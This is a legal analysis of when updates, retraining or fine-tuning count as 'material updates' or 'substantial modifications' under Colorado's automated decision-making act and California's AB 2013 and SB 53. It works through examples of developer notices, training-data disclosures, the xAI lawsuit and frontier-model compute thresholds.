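1. It is an update, patch, release, revision or new version of a covered ADMT, including its associated software, model parameters, default settings or documentation.
2. It is likely to materially affect either the system's outputs or performance, in a way relevant to its intended use, or the developer's stated intended use.
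3. The developer "knows or reasonably should know" of that likelihood.

The category of material updates is broad. A vendor's system prompt easily fits within "default settings". A new edition of the manual can be a material update on its own if it adds mortgages to the tool's stated uses. An update can count whether its effect is good or bad, so a vendor must tell lenders about retraining that makes the scores more accurate. A complete redesign that creates no new discrimination risk could escape the 2024 definition, but it would almost always be a material update under the 2026 one.

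The knowledge standard refers expressly to the developer, which settles a question the 2024 act left open. As under the 2024 act, a vendor gains nothing by declining to test a new version. But the standard concerns what was likely when the vendor made the update. Suppose the vendor compresses the model to make it run faster, tests it properly and finds no difference in the scores. Months later it discovers that people with short credit histories now score lower. The compression was not a material update, but the vendor probably owes a notice because it has learned of a limitation, and the act also requires notice of changes to a system's limitations.

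The definition refers to "an update" and has no rule for assessing several updates together. If each of ten updates moves the average score by half a point, the vendor may reasonably judge each one immaterial, even though together they move it by five points.

The definition excludes routine maintenance, cosmetic changes and bug fixes only if they "do not materially influence" the outputs, performance or stated use. For example, if a lending tool had been reading some applicants' monthly income as annual income, fixing the bug would change who gets a loan, so the vendor would have to notify lenders.

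This exclusion does very little, because a cosmetic change that is unlikely to affect the outputs already fails the main test. Unlike the main test, which concerns likely effects, the exclusion concerns actual effects, so it matters only when the developer expected a repair to have a material effect and it had none. In practice, it mostly reassures engineers who regularly fix minor bugs.

The exclusion's wording also creates a problem because section 6-1-1701(13) defines "materially influence" for a different purpose, deciding when an ADMT becomes covered. Under that definition, an ADMT's output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision and affects the outcome. The definition makes no sense in the exclusion, which concerns whether a change such as a bug fix influences an output such as a loan score, not whether an output influences a consequential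 decision.

A court would probably ignore the definition of "materially influence" here, because the section's definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires". The phrase would then mean the same as "materially affect" in the main test. A stricter reader might apply the definition's "non-de minimis" threshold and deny the exclusion to any bug fix with more than a trivial effect. Even then, a fix with a small effect would not become a material update, because it would still have to meet the main test. The mistake could still mislead a compliance team that reads the exclusion on its own.

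### One loan-scoring tool

Most ordinary changes to the loan-scoring tool are updates. Suppose the vendor retrains it on the last two years of repayments, and 6% of applicants cross the lender's cut-off in one direction or the other. This is a material update, because the outputs have changed in a way that matters for lending. It isn't an intentional and substantial modification, because the tool still scores loan applicants. If the vendor then trains the tool on personnel records and offers it to employers for ranking job applicants, that is an intentional and substantial modification.

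| Change | Intentional and substantial modification? | Material update? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor changes the colours of the results page | No | No |
| Vendor retrains the tool for the same loans and many scores change | No | Yes |
| Vendor corrects the misreading of monthly income | No | Yes |
| Vendor adds mortgages to the manual but leaves the software alone | Probably not | Yes |
| Vendor retrains the tool to rank job applicants | Yes | Yes |
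| Lender uses the unchanged tool to screen its own job applicants | No | No |

Substantial modifications and material updates overlap when a developer repurposes its own tool, because a new version that changes the stated use is also a material update. The distinction rarely matters for the notice, which the developer owes in either case. It matters more when someone else changes the tool, because only a substantial modification can make that person a developer.

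The case in the last row is the most worrying for consumers. A loan-scoring tool may assess job applicants poorly, yet no modification trigger applies because nobody has changed the tool. The lender would still have to give its job applicants the notices required of any deployer. For discrimination claims, the act protects the vendor from liability for uses that it didn't intend, document, market, advertise, configure or contract for.

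### Notice to deployers

Section 6-1-1702(2) requires a developer to notify each deployer of three things: material updates, intentional and substantial modifications, and changes to the system's intended use, limitations or risk mitigation. Mondaq's *Colorado enacts new ADMT law replacing Colorado AI Act* accurately lists them in nearly the same words, but a summary like this can hide how much the last item covers. Changes under that item don't have to be material, so a developer that adds a minor warning to its manual may have to notify deployers even though the new manual isn't a material update.

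The developer must give the notice "within a reasonable time", but the act does not set a number of days. The 2024 act, by contrast, gave developers 90 days to update their public statements. The deployer's deadline for explaining decisions suggests a practical limit. If a covered ADMT materially influences a decision against a consumer, the deployer must send an explanation within 30 days, along with instructions for requesting details such as the system's version number. If the vendor releases a new version on 1 March and the lender rejects an applicant the next day, the lender's explanation is due by 1 April. A notice that reached the lender in May would be too late to help with the explanation, so the delay would be hard to call reasonable.

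A developer's late notice can also affect the applicant. The deployer has to supply the version number and similar details only "to the extent" that it receives the necessary information from the developer. If the developer doesn't provide it, the lender may have a valid excuse for giving the applicant less information.

A developer that uses public release notes as its notice must still tell each deployer about them directly, not just post them on its website. An email with a link should be enough. The act doesn't specify how much detail a notice needs. "Improved model performance" might technically describe a retraining, but it would not help a lender explain why it rejected an applicant in March who had qualified in February.

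The developer owes notices only for a deployer's use of an ADMT that was marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed to materially influence consequential decisions. The lender that repurposes its loan scores for hiring therefore can't expect notices about their effect on job applicants. The act also refers to a covered ADMT "developed by the developer", although its definition of "developer" includes companies that only resell one. Such a reseller could argue, with some force, that it developed nothing and owes no notice. The argument is much weaker for a company that became a developer by modifying the system.

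The act has no rule for deciding when a modified system becomes a different one, so it is also unclear whom the vendor must notify after it makes a hiring version of its loan tool. If the hiring version replaces the old one, every lender needs to know. If the vendor sells it as a separate product, the lenders' system hasn't changed, and the sensible reading is that the vendor has created a second covered ADMT.

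A developer that sends a notice must still provide documentation covering the system's intended uses, training data, known limitations and instructions. The act sets no deadline for revising this documentation after an update. But the duty to make it available is continuous, and documentation describing a model that has since been replaced probably wouldn't satisfy that duty.

### Records of each version

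Developers must keep the records reasonably necessary to show that they complied, for at least three years after creating them. These include version identifiers, changelogs (lists of what changed in each version), documentation, and the notices of material updates they sent. The list doesn't include notices of intentional and substantial modifications. This is probably an oversight, and it probably has little effect because the general duty covers any record needed to prove that a developer sent a required notice.

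Deployers must also keep records for at least three years, but their period starts on the date of the consequential decision. Under the act, their records "may" include version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of material changes to mitigation measures.

Because the retention periods start on different dates, the vendor's records could expire before the lender's. Suppose the vendor writes the changelog for version 4 on 1 February 2027, and the lender uses that version to reject an applicant on 1 December 2029. The vendor can discard its changelog in February 2030, but the lender must keep its records of the decision until December 2032. If a dispute arises in 2031, the lender's copy of the changelog, if it kept one, may be the only surviving account of how version 4 differed from version 3. A careful lender would save each changelog when it arrives.

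The changelogs are also the best protection against a large change made through a series of small updates. The act doesn't require anyone to add the updates together, but an investigator with three years of changelogs could do so and ask whether the vendor should have recognised that the later updates were material.

### Who becomes a developer

Modifying an ADMT now makes someone a developer only if the change is "such that it becomes a covered ADMT". For example, a bank might use a tool that predicts which customers will respond to a marketing call. Marketing isn't a consequential decision, so the tool isn't covered. If a consultant modifies the bank's version to decide who qualifies for a loan, that version becomes covered and the consultant becomes a developer.

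Modification matters less than it did, because the act also treats as a developer anyone who offers, sells, leases, licenses or otherwise makes a covered ADMT commercially available. A staffing consultancy that licenses a self-learning hiring tool and supplies it to its clients would probably be a developer from the first day. Its status would no longer depend on what each client had written in an impact assessment. The modification provision mainly adds people like the bank's consultant, who change a system for someone else without supplying a product.

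Because of the word "becomes", a consultant who converts the loan-scoring tool to rank job applicants may not count as a developer, even though the conversion is clearly an intentional and substantial modification. Lenders already use the tool for consequential decisions, so it was a covered ADMT before the consultant changed it. It makes no sense that the consultant could avoid a developer's duties by starting from a loan-scoring tool instead of a marketing tool.

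Two readings could avoid this problem, though neither is certain. Under the first, "covered" describes a particular use rather than the whole product, so the employer's copy becomes covered when someone first adapts it for hiring. This fits the definition of "covered" well, because that definition depends on how someone uses the ADMT. Under the second, the consultant may "develop" a covered ADMT by converting the old one, since the act doesn't define "develops".

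The legislature also defined the noun "intentional and substantial modification" but not the verb phrase "intentionally and substantially modifies", which determines who becomes a developer. Courts would normally treat the two as forms of the same term. If they didn't, "substantially" might have its ordinary meaning and refer to the size of the change. If the consultant converted the marketing tool by changing one setting, the change would meet the defined test because the configured use would have changed materially, but it would be hard to call the change substantial in the ordinary sense.

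A company that adapts an ADMT for its own use usually doesn't become a developer, because the act excludes a person who develops and uses an ADMT for internal purposes and doesn't make it available to anyone else for a consequential decision. The bank could therefore convert the marketing tool with its own staff and owe only a deployer's duties. The act also excludes a company that supplies a component if somebody builds the component into a covered ADMT without the supplier's "actual knowledge". This standard is more lenient toward the supplier than the "reasonably should know" standard for updates.

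### When the earlier developer drops out

An earlier developer that made a covered ADMT commercially available is no longer a "developer" once an unaffiliated person modifies the ADMT in a way that changes its use. If a software company buys a loan-scoring tool, converts it for hiring and sells it to employers, the software company, not the original vendor, owes those employers documentation and notices. The legislature presumably intended this result.

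The relief clause is broader than the definition of an intentional and substantial modification. It doesn't require the change to be deliberate or the change of use to be material. It also covers "marketed" uses, which section 6-1-1701(12) omits. Suppose a lender unaffiliated with the vendor changes a setting so that the tool scores loans of up to $15,000 instead of $10,000. This slightly changes the configured use, so on a literal reading, the vendor is no longer a developer.

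The lender doesn't become a developer either, because its change wasn't a material change of use, the tool was already covered, and the lender uses it internally. Nobody would then owe the lender notice of the next update.

| Change to the loan-scoring tool | Is the original vendor still a developer? | Is the person who made the change a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Lender raises the loan limit in its own copy | No, on a literal reading | No |
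| Software company converts the tool and sells it to employers | No | Yes |
| Employer converts its own copy and uses it internally | No | No |
| Consultant converts an employer's copy but supplies no product of its own | No | Disputed, because the tool was already covered |

Even on a straightforward reading, nobody has a developer's duties after the employer's conversion. This makes some sense, because the employer knows what it did and doesn't need to notify itself. But it may know little about the original training data, which the vendor no longer has to describe.

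A court could avoid the loan-limit result by reading "modifies" in the relief clause to mean an intentional and substantial modification. The clause is meant to release a vendor from having to describe a product it no longer controls, and raising a loan limit hardly takes away that control. But the legislature used the full phrase elsewhere in the same subsection, and courts usually assume that different words have different meanings. The drafting history doesn't explain the difference. The bill as first introduced in the Colorado General Assembly had the same wording as the final act in all these provisions.

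A second literal reading would be more drastic, because the clause excludes the earlier *person* from the definition of "developer" without limiting the exclusion to the modified copy. A vendor with 200 customers could claim that one customer's change had released it from its duties to the other 199. A court would almost certainly reject this claim. The duty to notify applies to each "deployer's use" of a covered ADMT, which suggests that developer status should also be decided one deployer at a time.

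Until a court or the attorney general settles the matter, deployers can protect themselves by contract. A lender, for example, could require its vendor to keep sending update notices regardless of which settings the lender changes.

### The attorney general's draft rules

The attorney general can fix some of these problems, because the act allows rules that "implement and clarify" any part of it. The act requires rules by 1 January 2027 on the explanations that follow adverse decisions and on consumers' rights to correction and human review, but rules on modifications are optional.

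The rulemaking began in June with the Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The department, which the attorney general heads, asked whether the definitions of "developer" and "deployer" were sufficient and whether to account for other roles. Its questions about the act did not mention material updates or intentional and substantial modifications. The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) in August included questions about material influence, outside vendors that run an ADMT for a deployer, and the content of developers' disclosures, but none about changed systems.

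The draft rules of 11 August, which would become 4 CCR 904-6, leave the definitions of both kinds of change as they are. Rule 5, on developers' obligations, would add detail to the standing documentation but doesn't specify what an update notice must contain or what counts as a reasonable time. It also provides that developers "should" give deployers the instructions they need to "instruct, control, modify, and adjust" the system. A developer that followed this rule would be helping deployers make the sort of change that, on a literal reading of the relief clause, could end the developer's own duties.

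Rule 4 could affect update notices indirectly. It creates a "midstream developer" category for companies that build someone else's covered ADMT into their own covered product and supply the result to others. If its customers configure the product further before using it, a midstream developer must reasonably obtain the documentation from the developers of its components and make it available to those customers. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) describes this as extending obligations to midstream developers. Many of these companies would already be developers under the act because they sell a covered ADMT, so the rule adds a duty to collect and pass on other firms' documents.

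The draft rule covers "all" developer documentation, which might include update notices. But it refers to documentation created under section 6-1-1704, which contains the deployer's duties, although the developer's duties are in section 6-1-1702. If the department corrects this apparent mistake, a notice about a change to a language model could pass through a software company to the employer that uses its product. The rule sets no deadline for passing the notice on.

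The draft would also make update notices more important to deployers. Under Rule 6.4, a deployer would violate the act if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons why a covered ADMT materially influenced an adverse decision. If a vendor retrained a lender's tool without telling the lender, the lender might give the old reasons for a new score. Rule 6.6 would require deployers to make the tool's version number, if it has one, immediately available to consumers who follow a link or call a toll-free number. In practice, the lender would need to know which version had scored each applicant.

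The department circulated an interim draft on 6 October, about two weeks after the planned date given in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Crenshaw (2026) responded for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The changes Crenshaw discusses concern material influence, consumers' access to data and human review, and do not include a new definition of a modification or an update.

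The department's standard for minor outputs could still reduce the number of update notices. In August the department proposed two standards for when an output is too minor to materially influence a decision. One covered only trifling, trivial or incidental factors. The other, which Crenshaw reports that the department chose in October, allows an output to count as minor if independent factors "played a significantly larger role". Suppose a loan officer reviews bank statements, income and collateral, and gives the tool's score little weight. The tool might not be a covered ADMT as that lender uses it, and the vendor would then not have to notify the lender when it retrained the tool. The vendor may not know how much weight each lender gives the score, so it would be safer to notify all of them.

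Commenters concentrated on other parts of the rules. The closest request came from NetChoice, a technology trade association, which asked that a developer of general-purpose technology not become a covered developer because a customer "independently configures" it for consequential decisions. The relief clause and the limits on the duty to notify already partly do this, but a rule could also state which configurations count. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that the August draft's main definitions were too broad. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the 26 October hearing complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare. EPIC, which testified that day and filed comments with two other consumer groups, objected that the draft would let deployers avoid responsibility.

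The attorney general had not adopted final rules when the hearing opened, and it is unclear whether any have been adopted since. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) described California's separate regulations on automated decisions as finalised but explained Colorado's requirements from the text of the act. If the final rules follow the August draft on these points, companies will have to interpret a "material" change of use, a "reasonable time" and the relief clause from the statute alone.

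## California's training data law and its performance-based definition

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), which added sections 3110 and 3111 to the Civil Code, has a simpler test than either Colorado act. It defines a substantial modification as a "new version, new release, or other update" to a generative AI system or service that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The definition includes "the results of retraining or fine tuning".

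The definition doesn't mention intent, risk or use. A company that makes its chatbot much better or much worse at arithmetic has substantially modified it, even if the change harms nobody and customers keep using the chatbot as before.

### What counts as a material change

A substantial modification under AB 2013 requires an update, but the update's effect can be unintended. If a company compresses its chatbot's model to save money and the new version writes much worse computer code, that is a substantial modification even if the company expected no difference. AB 2013 has no equivalent of the "knows or reasonably should know" standard that Colorado applies to material updates, so a company that discovers the change a week after release has already missed the deadline, because the documentation is due before release. The safest course is to check the documentation before every release.

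The act doesn't define "materially", and the legal site Conventus Law lists the lack of a numerical threshold among the law's unanswered questions. Since the law is meant to inform consumers, a court might ask whether an ordinary user would care about the difference. An average score could fail to show a difference that users care about. For example, if an update raises a chatbot's overall test results by a point but makes its Spanish answers unreliable, its performance has materially changed for anyone who writes to it in Spanish.

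Law firms summarise this part of the definition differently. Mintz (2026) describes a substantial modification as any new version or release, or any other material change, which suggests that a new version number is enough. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) applies the material-change requirement to versions, releases and updates alike. The text supports Goodwin's reading, because the words "other update" imply that versions and releases are kinds of update, and the material-change requirement follows the whole list.

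The definition probably mentions retraining as an example of how functionality or performance can change, so a retraining that leaves the chatbot's answers practically the same would not count. A strict reader could still argue that every retraining counts because the definition names it.

A new system prompt or search tool can also be a substantial modification, although neither changes the training data. The act doesn't specify whether the developer must post anything new. If the developer's existing page is still accurate, leaving it online should be enough. But the act defines "train" to include testing and validating, so a developer that tested the new system prompt on a new set of questions may have to revise the page.

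Unlike Colorado's 2024 act, AB 2013 has no exemption for continued learning. A developer that retrains a chatbot every night on users' conversations could in principle need documentation before each material change. But the act accepts estimates for datasets that keep growing and a notice that data collection is continuing, so one well-written page could remain accurate for months.

### What developers must publish and when

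Developers had to post their first documentation by 1 January 2026, for systems released since 1 January 2022. After that, they must post documentation before each new system or substantial modification becomes publicly available to Californians, whether free or paid. The law has no grace period like the 90 days in Colorado's 2024 act. It probably covers a system from 2021 once the developer substantially modifies it, because the 2022 date applies to the modification as well as the system.

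Developers must post the documentation on their own websites and include a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The summary must cover twelve listed items, such as the datasets' sources, size and collection dates, but the list is not exhaustive. The legislature amended section 3111 in 2025, but only the grammar of one phrase changed, according to AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*.

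The twelve items do not include a version number or a description of what changed. A developer that must post documentation because of a modification may therefore not have to tell readers that the modification happened.

The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or the operation of aircraft in the national airspace. It also exempts systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes if they are available only to a federal entity.

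### Who becomes a developer

A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system or service for members of the public. The definition includes state and local agencies, so a city that fine-tunes a chatbot for its residents has the same duties as a software company. The technology newsletter Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the act has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight releases.

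California defined both "substantially modifies" and "substantial modification", which avoided the gap Colorado left in 2026 when it defined only the noun. If one company substantially modifies another's model and offers the result to the public, the original developer keeps its duties, and each company must document its own release.

The definition of "members of the public" excludes a developer's affiliates and a hospital's medical staff. The law probably doesn't cover an assistant that a company fine-tunes only for its own employees either, because the duty to post training data documentation applies only when a system is publicly available. Goodwin nevertheless advises companies with internally developed systems to check whether the law applies to them.

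### One fine-tuned open-weight model

Suppose a travel company downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 40,000 of its customer-service conversations and 5,000 artificial ones generated from them. It tests the fine-tuned model on 1,000 staff-written questions, then offers it as a free chatbot on its website in August 2026. The fine-tuning has materially changed how the model answers, so the company is a developer and must post documentation before the launch.

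| Required information | What the company could publish about its own data |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Its customer-service records and its staff |
| How the data serve the system's purpose | They teach and test answers about bookings and refunds |
| Number of data points | About 45,000 conversations and 1,000 test questions |
| Types of data points | Text conversations, and questions labelled with correct answers |
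| Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Some customer messages may be under copyright |
| Whether the company bought or licensed the data | No |
| Personal information and aggregate consumer information | Names and travel dates; no aggregate consumer information |
| Cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | Removal of card numbers to protect customers |
| Collection period and dates of first use | Collected since 2022 and continuing; first used in June 2026 |
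| Synthetic data generation | Yes, for 5,000 conversations |

The law is less clear about what the company must disclose about the base model's training data, which the company never saw. The duty in section 3111 covers data "used by the developer to train" the system. The company used only its own conversations and questions, so under this wording it need not disclose anything about the base model's data. But the summary must cover the datasets "used in the development" of the system, which clearly included the base model's data.

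The narrower reading is probably right, although one textual argument supports the broader duty. The items on licensing and cleaning repeat the words "by the developer", which would be unnecessary if the whole list covered only the developer's own data. But the summary is one part of the documentation about data that the developer used, so it should not extend further than that documentation. The broader duty would also often be impossible to meet, and AB 2013 lacks the "to the extent known" qualification that Colorado included in its 2026 act.

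The company would still be wise to name the base model, link to any documentation from its original developer and say that it can't describe the original training data. Otherwise, a reader could think the chatbot was trained only on the 45,000 conversations.

If the company had written a system prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, it would probably still be a developer, because it would have designed a chatbot for the public. But on the narrower reading, its documentation would describe little more than the test questions.

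### Documentation by company rather than by version

OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Inflection AI have all posted documentation that describes their models as a group. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a single short page that doesn't name any model or version. It describes datasets of "trillions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one) from public sources, partners, users, human trainers and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018 and first used the datasets in 2021. The wording was the same in June and August 2026. Both times, the page had a recent "updated" label but no list of changes, so readers could not tell what, if anything, OpenAI had revised.

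In Europe, OpenAI does publish documentation for individual models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), prepared under the EU's AI Act, names the model, dates the summary and states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) has the same format. Even these summaries do not record each update, because the GPT-6 Astra summary also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle".

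According to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Anthropic's California documentation states that the collection period for public data varies and refers readers to each model's system card for it. Johnston, a critic of the disclosures, checked the card for Claude Opus 4.7 and found no collection period. Neither document gave the dates when Anthropic first used its datasets, one of the twelve items the law requires. Johnston still considered Anthropic's disclosure the longest from any large developer and, by many measures, the most detailed.

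In mid-January 2026 Goodwin found documents only from OpenAI and Anthropic, missing earlier disclosures by Inflection AI and xAI. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement*, dated 22 December 2025, covers its large language models in one document. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, included a limited disclosure in a safety framework dated 30 December. Companies that build applications have also posted documentation. For example, *AI Models and Training Data*, from the writing-tool company QuillBot, cites section 3111.

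The act doesn't clearly prohibit a company-wide page. It requires a high-level summary, and one page can cover several systems. But the duty concerns the data used to train a particular system, and a reader of OpenAI's page can't tell whether two of its models used the same data. The page is most open to challenge on dates, because the act requires developers to disclose when they first used the datasets, and a single company-wide year of 2021 doesn't show when OpenAI first used data that it added for a later model.

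General documentation also makes the modification trigger much less important. If a page is broad enough to describe every model a company has made, a new version will rarely make it inaccurate. A developer can then retrain its chatbot ten times, treat each retraining as a substantial modification and leave the same text online. The low threshold for updates achieves little unless the law also requires documentation detailed enough to reflect changes in the data. As of January 2026, the attorney general had not issued guidance on this (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

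### xAI's constitutional challenge

The required level of detail is also central to xAI's lawsuit against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The company, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first documentation was due. In April 2026, it sued separately over Colorado's act.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional arguments. It contends that the law takes trade secrets without compensation, because the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets and its methods of cleaning them are valuable only while rivals don't know them. It argues that California is compelling the company to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. It also calls the law too vague to follow.

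xAI argues that the act is vague because it doesn't define "dataset", "data point" or "high-level summary". It also objects that the act refers to data used to "train" a system in one place and data used in its "development" in another, the same inconsistency that creates a problem for the travel company. In its motion, xAI doesn't challenge the definition of a substantial modification as vague, even though it says it regularly updates its existing models.

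Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that xAI's trade-secret claim depends on how much the law requires companies to disclose. If the attorney general accepts disclosures as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would expose anything valuable. xAI's stronger argument may be that the law applies to models released before the legislature passed it, when developers could reasonably have expected to keep this information private.

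Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement in early March 2026. He found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which gets less protection than other speech, and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The state told that court in July that the law requires factual information to help consumers choose between models, which it called "classic commercial speech", as reported in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The judges heard argument on 18 November. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end.

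The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the district court has paused its proceedings until the appeal is over. Developers must still comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief for xAI, so a win for the company would not by itself strike down the act. But according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling on compelled speech could threaten other disclosure laws, including SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that the state would probably win.

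## California's SB 53 and its undefined term

California defined "substantial modification" in AB 2013. A year later, it used nearly the same phrase in SB 53, its law on frontier models, without defining it. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Only large frontier developers must explain how they decide when a model has been substantially modified.

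### When a report is due and what it contains

Section 22757.12(c) of the Business and Professions Code requires the developer to publish the report on its website before it deploys the model or at the same time. The contents depend on the developer's size:

| Developer | Required contents |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | The developer's website; a way for people to contact it; the model's release date; supported languages; types of output, such as text or images; intended uses; general restrictions or conditions on use |
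| Large frontier developers, in addition | Summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments made under the developer's framework, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken under the framework |

Neither list includes a description of what changed or the amount of computing power used in training. A reader has to compare the two reports to find out how a modified model differs from its predecessor.

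A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, whether as a paid online service or a free download of its weights. Access for the "primary purpose" of development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can send a modified model to an outside laboratory for safety tests without publishing a report. A trial release to 10,000 paying customers would be harder to exclude, because most of them would use the model for their own work even if the developer also collected their feedback.

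A developer's own staff are not third parties, so the developer could modify a model twenty times for internal use without having to publish a transparency report. Large frontier developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

Under SB 53, a developer that substantially modifies an existing model must publish the report only if it deploys the modified version. Some summaries do not make this clear. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the report as due before a developer deploys a new model or substantially modifies an existing one.

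### What "substantially modified" could mean

Section 22757.11 defines twelve terms, including "property" and "model weight", but not "substantially modified". The phrase appears three times in the act, all in section 22757.12, each time without explanation.

A court could look to AB 2013's test of functionality and performance. The legislature clearly knew about that law, because the official summary at the start of SB 53 describes it. But SB 53 doesn't adopt AB 2013's definition, even though its whistleblower provisions adopt other definitions by citing the sections that contain them. AB 2013's definition is also meant to determine when the public needs new information about training data, whereas SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk.

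In ordinary English, a substantial modification can be a large change or one with important effects. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a few hundred examples and, as a side effect, it stops refusing requests for help with dangerous viruses, the change is tiny in terms of training but very important for catastrophic risk. If the developer instead spends months teaching the model twelve more languages, the change is large but may barely affect that risk.

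The required contents of the report under SB 53 suggest that adding languages to a model and removing its refusals should both count as substantial modifications. New languages would make the old report wrong about which languages the model supports, and the loss of refusals would make a large developer's risk summaries misleading. It is sensible to call a modification substantial if it makes the old report wrong or misleading, but the act doesn't adopt this test. The test can't be applied to every detail in the report, because each new version has a new release date, and that alone can't make a modification substantial.

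The act also counts computing power used for "material modifications" to a model and requires a large developer to publish any "material modification" to its framework. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the act doesn't define the second phrase either. The different wording suggests that a "material" modification may not always be a "substantial" one, but the act gives no way to tell them apart.

### The test that large developers write for themselves

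Section 22757.12(a)(6) partly makes up for the missing definition by requiring large frontier developers to describe in their frameworks how they determine when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". It doesn't require a particular method, so a developer could use scores on dangerous-capability tests, the amount of additional training, or a committee's judgement.

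The developer's test probably serves only to inform the public of how the developer interprets the law, and doesn't decide when a report is due, though this is unclear. The act requires a report for any substantially modified version and doesn't add "as determined under the framework", although it does refer to the framework when it describes the risk assessments that a report must include. "Substantially modified" must also have a meaning independent of the framework, because smaller developers don't have one. In practice, though, a court would probably hesitate to rule against a large developer that had published a reasonable test and followed it.

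The developer's test can also require more than the act does, because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to publish a new report whenever a model's score on a biology test rises by ten percentage points. If an update raises the score by twelve points, the developer must publish a report even if a court wouldn't consider the change substantial. This gives developers a reason to write vague tests that are very hard to violate, such as a promise to decide "case by case."

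A developer can also change its test after seeing what the test would require. It has 30 days after materially modifying its framework to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore relax the test on 1 March, release a modified model without a report on 2 March, and publish the new test on 31 March. The developer would still have broken the law if the model was substantially modified in the act's sense. But outsiders would have had no chance to object before the release, and the published test would have been out of date until 31 March.

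### What smaller frontier developers must do

Suppose a startup with $300 million in annual revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer, so it must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a substantially modified version. But it doesn't need a framework, so it has no duty to write a test for which modifications are substantial.

The startup could follow a large competitor's published test, and the act encourages disclosures that match industry best practice, but that test can't bind the startup. The startup's safest course is to compare each update with its last report. If the new version can produce images or has a new intended use, the old report is no longer accurate and the startup should publish another.

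This comparison would miss the changes that matter most for safety. If reinforcement learning makes the model much better at breaking into computer networks, its languages, outputs and stated uses may all stay the same. The startup should probably still treat the model as substantially modified, but its new report could repeat the old one with a later release date. The missing definition therefore matters less for small developers than for large ones, because a small developer's report doesn't have to cover catastrophic risk and the act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

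At a hearing in September 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, described this as a "more limited obligation" for smaller companies, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. A growing company may soon lose its exemption from the framework duty. If the startup's revenue passes $500 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and must have a framework, including a test for modifications, with no extra time to write one. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so a takeover by a big technology company could also end the exemption.

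### How later training can create a frontier model

The act is much more precise about when a model is large enough to be a frontier model. The threshold of 10^26 computing operations covers the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer.

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 90% of the threshold. The next year it uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning:

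9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 11 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The later training creates a frontier model, although neither stage would have done so alone. The company must publish a transparency report when it deploys this version, whether or not the modification is substantial. The original model was below the threshold, so this version is a new frontier model rather than a modified version of an existing one.

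If the company had no other frontier models, the later training also makes it a frontier developer. It can become one before the total passes 10^26, because the definition covers a person who has begun training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power. A company that planned both stages from the start was arguably a frontier developer as soon as the original run began. Even so, it could release the 9 × 10^25 version without a transparency report, because that version was not yet a frontier model.

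The better reading of SB 53 is that a model becomes a new frontier model only once, when its total training compute passes 10^26 operations, and that later changes to it require a report only if they are substantial. Every later version also has a total above 10^26. If that made each one a new frontier model, developers would have to produce a report for every update that involved training, and the words "substantially modified" would have almost no effect. A complete successor trained from scratch would still be a new model.

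| Original training | Later training by the same company | Total | Is a transparency report due on deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^25 | No, because it is not a frontier model |
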